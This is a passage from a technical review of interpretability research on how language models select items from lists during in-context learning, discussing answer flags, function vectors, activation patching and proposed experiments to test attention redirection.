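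### Evidence from multiple-choice questions

Results on multiple-choice questions suggest that flags may matter less than the planted-flag test implies. *“Correct Answer Features” Cannot Explain Multiple Choice Capabilities* examines the idea that models mark the correct option at its last tokens, and points out that this can't work for every question. If the options are two hands in rock-paper-scissors, the model can't tell whether the first hand wins until it has read the second.

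The post also compares the attention heads that models use when the question comes before the options and when it comes after them. It covers three combinations of model and question type, each with at least 90% accuracy in both orders. In one, Llama 3.1 70B Instruct answered easy science questions with 98.6% accuracy when the question came first and 91.8% when the options came first. The lists of heads that account for 80% of the direct effect on the correct answer were nearly identical for the two orders, and the most important heads were ranked the same in both.

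The post's evidence counts against a completely separate mechanism for question-first prompts, but is compatible with flags that the same heads read. We might expect different heads to matter if the model used flags in one order and not in the other, but the list includes only heads that affect the output directly. A head that copies the letter of the correct option could do so in both orders, with its attention guided by a flag in one and by a condition in its query in the other. The post acknowledges that a circuit using flags could rely on the same heads or on indirect effects that the analysis doesn't measure.

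### From questions to solved examples

In an in-context learning prompt, the examples come before the new list. After ten examples, the model may already have inferred that it should give the last word when it reads "bread, stone, wheel", so it could flag an item while reading the list. When researchers instead add a function vector at the final token of a prompt without examples, the model has already read the list, so the vector comes too late to make it flag "wheel" during reading.

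A model may therefore perform the same selection task in two ways. With examples, it could flag the right item and then retrieve it. With an added function vector, it would have to find the item another way, such as with a query that attends to the end of the list. The vector's success would then show that the model can select the item at the final token, but not necessarily that it does so when it has examples.

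This is an inference, and neither part of it has been tested directly. Sharma and colleagues tested flags only with questions stated in words and conditions about meaning. A model might not treat ten examples the way it treats an explicit question, particularly when the rule is about position.

Flagging would also be easier for some position rules than for others. The model can flag the first word as soon as it reads it, but it can't normally flag the last word. If every example has exactly three words, though, it could flag the third word as the last and the second as the middle. Todd and colleagues' datasets have a fixed number of words per list, so a model could use this shortcut on them. The model can't reliably flag the alphabetically first word until it has read the whole list.

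Flags could also affect what a function vector contains, since it comes from prompts with examples. If an item in each of those prompts is already flagged, the heads at the final token might convey only "copy the flagged item", which would be useless in a prompt with no flagged item. The weak transfer of queries from question-first prompts shows that something similar can happen. But in the largest Llama 2, the vectors for list tasks seem to convey which item to take, so at least part of the rule must be available at the final token, even if the model also uses flags.

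### Where in the prompt task vectors appear

If a model uses the examples to flag items, information about the task must be available before the model reads the list. In *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models*, Li, Campbell and colleagues (2025) looked for this information at different tokens in Gemma 3 models with 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters and Qwen3 models with 4, 8 and 14 billion. Their 14 simple tasks include giving the first, middle or last of five words and picking the one fruit or colour from a list of three.

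The prompts follow Todd and colleagues' format, with the same "Q", line break, "A" and two colons in every query. Li and colleagues saved the residual stream at each of these tokens in prompts with examples, then inserted it at the corresponding token in a prompt without examples, using the layer that worked best for each token and task. This extends Hendel and colleagues' method from the final token to the other format tokens.

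In most tasks, only the vector taken from the colon before the answer could make the model perform the task. Vectors from the other four tokens gave accuracies close to zero. In Gemma 3, the exceptions among the simple tasks were naming the company that makes a product, picking the colour from among animals, and giving the first of five words. Li and colleagues think these partial successes probably come from cases where the answer starts with the same token as the input, so a model that just repeats the input appears to be right.

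Vectors from the colon before the answer also get better as the number of examples increases. This was true of 12 of the 14 tasks in Gemma 3. The exceptions were counting the colours and counting the fruits in a list, where vectors from prompts with 32 examples recovered less than half of the accuracy the model achieved with the examples themselves.

Li and colleagues call these task representations "just-in-time" because they appear when the model needs them. Similarly, when a prompt requires several answer words, each from a different task, the vector at the colon mainly conveys the first task, and usable vectors for the later tasks appear at the commas between the answers. In Gemma 3 27B, inserting a vector from the matching comma gave 41.3% accuracy on the next word, compared with 0.3% for a vector from the colon.

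### Task information before the list

Information about the task is present well before a usable task vector appears after the list, so a model may still be able to flag items. Li and colleagues trained simple linear classifiers to identify the task from the residual stream at each format token. After at least one complete example, the classifiers could distinguish the 14 tasks almost perfectly at every format token, including the two that precede the input. Differences in vocabulary explain some of this success, since only some tasks involve fruits or countries. But accuracy was also high on nine list tasks with the same vocabulary, including giving the first, the middle or the last of five words.

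Classifiers trained only on the other four format tokens also worked at the colon before the answer. In Gemma 3 27B, they identified list-operation tasks with 74.5% accuracy and other tasks with 100%. Guessing among all the tasks would give about 3%. The model therefore represents which task it is doing in a partly consistent way across the prompt, but a classifier can't show whether the model uses this information.

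Another experiment provides better evidence that a model can have some usable information about the task before it reads the list. Li and colleagues took the residual stream at the colon after "Q", which comes before the list, and inserted it at the colon before the answer in a prompt without examples. This partly restored performance, though the effect varied by task and model. They excluded queries whose answer is the first word of the input, so simply repeating that word can't explain the result.

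The negative results are still evidence against the simplest version of early flagging. If the list items got the task only from the colon after "Q", inserting that colon's stream into the same place in a new prompt should have allowed the model to flag the right item. In most tasks this failed. But the items can also attend directly to the examples, and the experiment changed only one token's stream at one layer. Even if the insertion produced a flag, the final token might have lacked the information needed to retrieve it.

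Li and colleagues never patched the list items, where Sharma and colleagues found flags. A flag on "wheel" would not be a task vector anyway, because it would mark only one word in one list. Moving it to a format token in another prompt would not lead the model to select the last word there. Li and colleagues' study therefore shows where a single vector can convey a whole task, but not whether the model also prepares the answer earlier.

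Results from Qwen3 may hint at two mechanisms, but flags are unlikely to be the main explanation for them. In all three sizes, vectors from prompts with 32 examples recovered less than half of the model's accuracy on "first of five". Flags could explain this if the model normally flags the first word as it reads the list, because a vector inserted after the list would miss that step. But the vectors did just as badly on English to French, which has no list, and the tasks for the middle and last words weren't among the failures.

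Li and colleagues repeated the comparison of format tokens with function vectors in Qwen3, choosing the attention heads separately for each task and token. The useful vectors again appeared mainly at the colon before the answer. They couldn't get function vectors to work in Gemma 3, perhaps because of how that model normalises its residual stream and how much the stream grows in later layers.

### Testing for flags in prompts with examples

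Researchers could test for flags directly by writing two prompts that end with the same list, "bread, stone, wheel". Both prompts would use the same example lists, but the examples would demonstrate "first word" in one and "last word" in the other. Researchers would then run the "last word" prompt, replacing the vectors at the final list in every layer with those from the "first word" prompt.

The model should now answer "bread" if it relies on flags, but still answer "wheel" if it finds the word from the final token without them. The replacement should include the commas and the line break, since these could also hold flags. Both prompts have the same final list in the same place, so the swap would preserve information about the order of the words. Vectors from neutral text would not preserve this information, so Sharma and colleagues' method of erasing flags is less suitable for tasks about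 position.

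## Do function vectors themselves redirect attention to list positions?

If a function vector for "last word" redirects attention, adding it should make later heads attend more to the last word of the list, and holding their attention fixed should remove most of its effect. No experiment found so far tests either prediction with a vector for a list position. In the closest experiment, researchers moved a question from one prompt to another. Later heads shifted their attention to the new answer, but shifting their attention without moving the question didn't reliably make the model give that answer.

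### Moving a question between prompts

Variengien and Winsor (2023), in *Look Before You Leap*, studied tasks in which a request picks one item out of a context. For example, a story is set in Valencia, its main character is Christopher, and the request asks for either the city or the character. They ran a model on one prompt and saved the whole residual stream at the final token after a chosen layer. They then inserted it at the same layer while the model ran on a second prompt with a different story and question. In Pythia-2.8B, the model's answer to the second prompt depended on which layer they chose.

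| Layer of the patch | Question the model answers | Story the answer comes from |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before 13 | Second prompt's | Second prompt's |
| 15 and 16 | First prompt's | Second prompt's |
| After 27 | First prompt's | First prompt's |

At layers 15 and 16, the residual stream seems to contain the question but not yet its answer, which later layers retrieve from the second story. The patched model was as accurate as the unpatched model is on ordinary prompts.

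Variengien and Winsor repeated this on 15 tasks, including translation and reading code, with 18 models of up to 70 billion parameters. They kept the 106 combinations of model and task in which the model was more than 70% accurate. In 98 of them, a patch at the best layer gave the right answer at least 70% of its usual probability. One exception was continuing patterns of random letters, where the effect seemed to be absent in large models.

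The patch also worked when one prompt put the question before the story and the other put it after. The final token can therefore hold a usable request even when the model reads the question first. Filter-head queries from question-first prompts transferred much worse, but this patch moves the entire stream, which may contain information those queries lack.

In the largest Llama 2, the patch worked best around layer 42 of 80 on every task. Function vectors for list tasks often stop working around layer 48 of the same model. Both results would make sense if retrieval happens in the layers just above 42, though the similar depths don't prove that the patch and the function vectors rely on the same mechanism.

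### Changing only the attention

In the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia, Variengien and Winsor patched residual streams from prompts that asked for the character's name into prompts that asked for the season. The average probability of the season fell from 0.51 to almost zero, and that of the name rose to 0.69. Attention heads that had attended to the season stopped doing so, and others started attending to the name. These other heads attended to the name only about 7% less than in ordinary prompts that asked for the name after the same story.

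The researchers then left the season question in place and changed only the attention, setting every head's attention over the story to its values from the ordinary name prompts. The season's probability fell to 0.06, so the original answer had depended on where the heads attended. But the name's probability reached only 0.14, far below the 0.69 from patching the whole stream.

The missing part may come from feed-forward layers. Their direct contribution to the name was close to normal after the full patch but 26% lower when only the attention changed. Variengien and Winsor speculate that late feed-forward layers still have access to the season question and suppress an answer that doesn't fit it.

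If so, redirected attention might be more effective in function-vector tests that give no examples, because those prompts contain no competing question. The experiment also omits the opposite test, patching the whole stream while keeping the old attention, so we can't tell whether the full patch needs the shift in attention. These requests also select by role, such as "the city", whereas a vector for "last word" would have to select by position.

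### Choosing the next task from a list

In *Goal Encoding in LLMs*, Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026) changed the queries of attention heads that read an ordered list. Their prompts list two to four programming tasks, such as checking whether any word is a palindrome, and a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model writes code for each in turn. The researchers first looked for what they call goal heads, whose outputs carry the next task in a form that works in another programming language.

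To test what the goal heads search for, the researchers took the queries from a prompt where the model had finished two tasks and inserted them into a prompt where it had finished only one. In the table, letters stand for tasks.

| Prompt | Tasks in order | Already finished | Next task |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Source | A, C, B | A and B | C |
| Destination | A, B, D | A | B |
| Destination with source queries | A, B, D | A | D in about 57% of cases |

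Swapping the queries of the same number of random heads produced D in only about 3% of cases, so the queries help determine which list item the model chooses. The switch to D makes more sense if the queries carry information about which tasks are finished than if they specify an ordinal position. C is second in the source list and B is second in the destination list, so a query for "the second task" would have left the answer at B.

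The goal heads also have a different role from the later heads in the redirection explanation. Their attention selects a task, and their summed output passes that task to later layers. This output contains the result of a selection, whereas a function vector for "last word" would have to contain the rule for making a selection.

Sen Sharma and colleagues also summed the goal heads' outputs on Todd and colleagues' example prompts and injected the sum into a prompt that asked the model to describe the operation. The model described 49.9% of transformation rules correctly but only 9.0% of selection rules. The goal heads may carry little information about selection rules, since the researchers chose the heads using programming tasks. The model might also be able to use a rule it can't describe.

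### Attention to the examples

Function-vector heads attend to the solved examples and build the vector from them. The redirection explanation is about later heads, which attend to the new list after the vector is in place. Evidence about the function-vector heads therefore doesn't show what the later heads do.

Wang and colleagues (2026) studied the function-vector heads and found that a prompt's function vector is close to a weighted sum of vectors from its examples. The weights depend on each example's position in the prompt and are the same across a batch of prompts.

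To test whether the heads attend more to clear examples, the researchers mixed them with ambiguous ones, using two ambiguous examples for every clear one. An ambiguous past-tense example might be "put → put", which also fits the rule "copy the word". In prompts with ten past-tense examples, three were clear. When no example could draw on the others, those three received 32% of the heads' attention to examples, close to the 30% that an even split would give. When examples could draw on earlier ones, as they normally do, the share was 61%. The extra attention to clear examples disappeared when the researchers gave the ambiguous examples the keys of clear ones.

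Wang and colleagues then measured whether this change in attention improves the vector. Let $F(a, b)$ be the accuracy of the resulting vector on prompts without examples. Here $a$ is 1 if the queries and keys come from a normal run and 0 if they come from a run in which the examples are isolated, and $b$ does the same for the values. The contribution of the queries and keys is

$$\phi_{QK} = \tfrac12\big[F(1,0) - F(0,0)\big] + \tfrac12\big[F(1,1) - F(0,1)\big]$$

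The formula averages the gain from normal queries and keys over both settings of the values. The contribution of the queries and keys was usually larger than that of the values, and more consistently positive.

That result shows only that queries and keys help the model build a better function vector, not that the vector itself works through queries. Wang and colleagues leave open how later layers use the vector. They also didn't test selection by position. An ambiguous example for that task might be "pen, road, pen → pen", which fits both "first word" and "last word".

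### What a working vector can leave out

A function vector that works may still not encode a general rule. In *Causality ≠ Invariance*, Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026) extracted function vectors for seven concepts, including antonyms and plurals, from open-ended and multiple-choice prompts. In four models with 7 to 72 billion parameters, vectors for the same concept were nearly at right angles when they came from different question formats. In the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, vectors from the same format had an average cosine similarity of 0.90.

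The prompt format also affected what the vectors did. In one example, the task was to give an antonym of "salty". A vector from English open-ended prompts raised the probability of "sweet" by 56 percentage points. One from French prompts favored the beginnings of French words for "sweet", and one from multiple-choice prompts raised the probability of an opening bracket by 53 points.

Opiełka and colleagues also selected heads whose outputs were similar for the same concept in every format. In each model, the top ten of these heads and the top ten function-vector heads overlapped by at most one. Vectors from the new set raised "sweet" by 35 to 54 points whichever format they came from. But they had smaller effects overall when the formats matched, and almost none on prompts without examples.

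*When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) describes a related problem with a model that tracks a changing state. Function vectors from prompts with examples transferred poorly to the traces the model normally continues, so the researchers built new ones from those traces.

Two vectors at right angles can have the same effect on attention. A head in the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 turns a stream of 8,192 numbers into a query of only 128, so many vectors produce the same query. For list tasks, the high similarity between vectors within a format is more of a problem. If the vectors for "first word" and "last word" have equal length and a cosine similarity of 0.90, their difference is only $\sqrt{2 - 2 \times 0.90} \approx 0.45$ times as long as either one. Most of each vector's effect could then be unrelated to position.

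There may also be rules that a single vector can't convey. *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* proposes that an injected vector acts like one example made by blending the examples in the original prompt. In a simplified transformer without softmax, a model with one example can only learn a mapping of the form $W = uv^\top$. Suppose such a mapping has to turn $x$ into $y$ and also $y$ into $x$:

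$$y = (v \cdot x)\,u, \qquad x = (v \cdot y)\,u$$

Both $x$ and $y$ are multiples of $u$, so $y = cx$ for some number $c$. Applying the mapping twice gives $x = c^2 x$, so $c$ is 1 or −1. The mapping can therefore leave a vector unchanged or reverse its sign, but it can't swap two unrelated vectors.

The paper tested this on a 7-billion-parameter Llama model with tasks that combine a mapping and its reverse. For example, the model has to change small letters to capitals and capitals to small letters. These are the accuracies:

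| Task | Vector, one direction | Vector, reverse | Ten examples, both | Vector, both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Small and capital letters | 0.91 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.55 |
| Present tense and "-ing" form | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.80 | 0.41 |
| Singular and plural | 0.78 | 0.89 | 0.76 | 0.51 |
| English and French | 0.84 | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.35 |

The letter task gives the clearest result, because the model does the combined task perfectly when it has examples. With the vector, it can give the right letter but doesn't reliably choose between upper and lower case. The French result is less informative because the model struggles even with examples.

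Antonyms, which also work in both directions, are an exception. The vector scores 0.73 on them, compared with 0.83 for examples. The paper treats antonyms as a sign reversal, but real models also have feed-forward layers, which could let them do more than the simplified transformer.

The vectors in this test come from the whole residual stream, as in Hendel and colleagues' method, and the tasks don't involve lists. Taking the first or last word of a list doesn't require the model to swap anything, so the limit may not apply there. A mixed rule, such as "give the last word of a list of animals but the first word of a list of tools", would be closer to the tasks in the test.

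### A test with lists of different lengths

Before testing how a vector works, researchers would need to know which rule it carries. Suppose they extract a vector for "middle word" from lists of three single-token words, in Todd and colleagues' format. In every list, the middle word is also the second word and the word five tokens before the final colon, so the vector could carry any of these three rules. Researchers could tell them apart with a list of seven single-token words, where each rule picks a different word.

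| Rule carried by the vector | Word chosen from a list of seven |
| --- | --- |
| Middle word | Fourth |
| Second word | Second |
| Word five tokens before the final colon | Sixth |

Average accuracy could hide the difference. If half the test lists had three words and half had seven, a vector that always made the model output the second word would score 50% on "middle word". If the unaltered model always repeated the first word, it would score zero, and 50% would look like a success.

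The researchers should therefore extract vectors for "first", "middle" and "last" from the same lists of three, five and seven words, where some words are one token long and others are three. No list should repeat a word. They should record which word the model gives for each test list and whether it is correct. They should also vary the text between the list and the final colon to test whether a "last word" vector depends on distance.

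The next step is to add each vector to the same list and record where the later heads attend. For a given head, the vectors for "middle" and "first" can be compared by

$$\Delta = \log\frac{\alpha_{\text{middle}}}{\alpha_{\text{first}}}\bigg|_{v_{\text{middle}}} - \;\log\frac{\alpha_{\text{middle}}}{\alpha_{\text{first}}}\bigg|_{v_{\text{first}}}$$

A positive $\Delta$ means the "middle" vector moves the head's attention towards the middle word. The ratio excludes attention to the rest of the prompt. If $\Delta$ is positive for lists of every length, the vector redirects attention, but the redirection may not cause the change in the answer.

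The researchers could test this by fixing the later heads' attention, as in the proposed test with "first" and "last" vectors, but exchanging the saved weights in both directions. This would show whether the change in attention is necessary and whether it is sufficient. If the vectors redirect attention, both answers should match the attention weights. If they affect the choice among words already copied, both answers should match the vector, and if they only strengthen a default tendency to copy, neither answer should change. The middle word is useful because a model is less likely to copy it by default than the first or last. Cheng and colleagues froze attention similarly, by imposing at each step the weights from a run without the added vector.

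Swapping queries instead of attention weights should give almost the same result, since the list items' keys are identical in both runs. *Don't Lose Focus* (2026) points out that a change in queries is easier to trace than the combined effects of a vector in the residual stream. Both runs use the same list, so the researchers could swap the queries after rotary encoding, as *How VLMs Plan What's Next* does with runs that share positions.

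Blocking attention to the middle word would be less informative. The final token could no longer obtain the word, so the model would probably fail whether the vector redirects attention or affects the choice among copied words. But starting the block at successively later layers would show by which layer the final token has copied the word.

The results will probably be mixed, as they were when Variengien and Winsor changed only the attention. Wang and colleagues' formula for separating two contributions can also be used here. Let $D$ be the model's score for the middle word minus its score for the first word. These are made-up values:

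| | Attention from "first" run | Attention from "middle" run |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "First" vector | −4 | 1 |
| "Middle" vector | −2 | 4 |

Changing the attention raises $D$ by 5 with the "first" vector and by 6 with the "middle" vector, an average of 5.5. Changing both the vector and the attention raises it by 8. Attention would therefore account for 5.5 of the 8 points, and the vector's other effects for 2.5.

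The exchange should start with all later heads, because the heads that matter can vary between prompts. In Variengien and Winsor's closer study, on average only 18% of the components with the largest direct effects were the same from one prompt to another. One head helped to retrieve the city only when it was "Cusco", and another only when it was "Valencia". Disabling a small group of heads can also miss an effect. Sen Sharma and colleagues' model could still do most of its tasks without 122 goal heads, but its performance fell sharply when they disabled 250.

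Once the researchers have found a group of heads that matters, they could force those heads to attend to each word in the list in turn. If these heads copy the word into the answer, the answer should change to whichever word they are forced to attend to. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) uses this kind of test on models that report where in a prompt researchers have injected a concept. It fixes the attention of selected heads on a token at another position, then records whether the model reports the new position, the original one or something else.

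All of these tests add a vector to a prompt without examples, so they can't show whether a model uses the same mechanism when it has examples. To test this, researchers could reuse the pair of "first word" and "last word" prompts from the proposed test for answer flags. They would save the function-vector heads' outputs from the "last word" prompt and path-patch them into the queries of later heads in the "first word" prompt, a technique that *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023) also describes. If attention moved to the last word and the model gave that word as its answer, the function-vector heads would be redirecting attention as part of the model's normal computation. If the added vector redirected attention but this patch had little effect, the model might rely on something else when it has examples, such as an answer flag on the first word.
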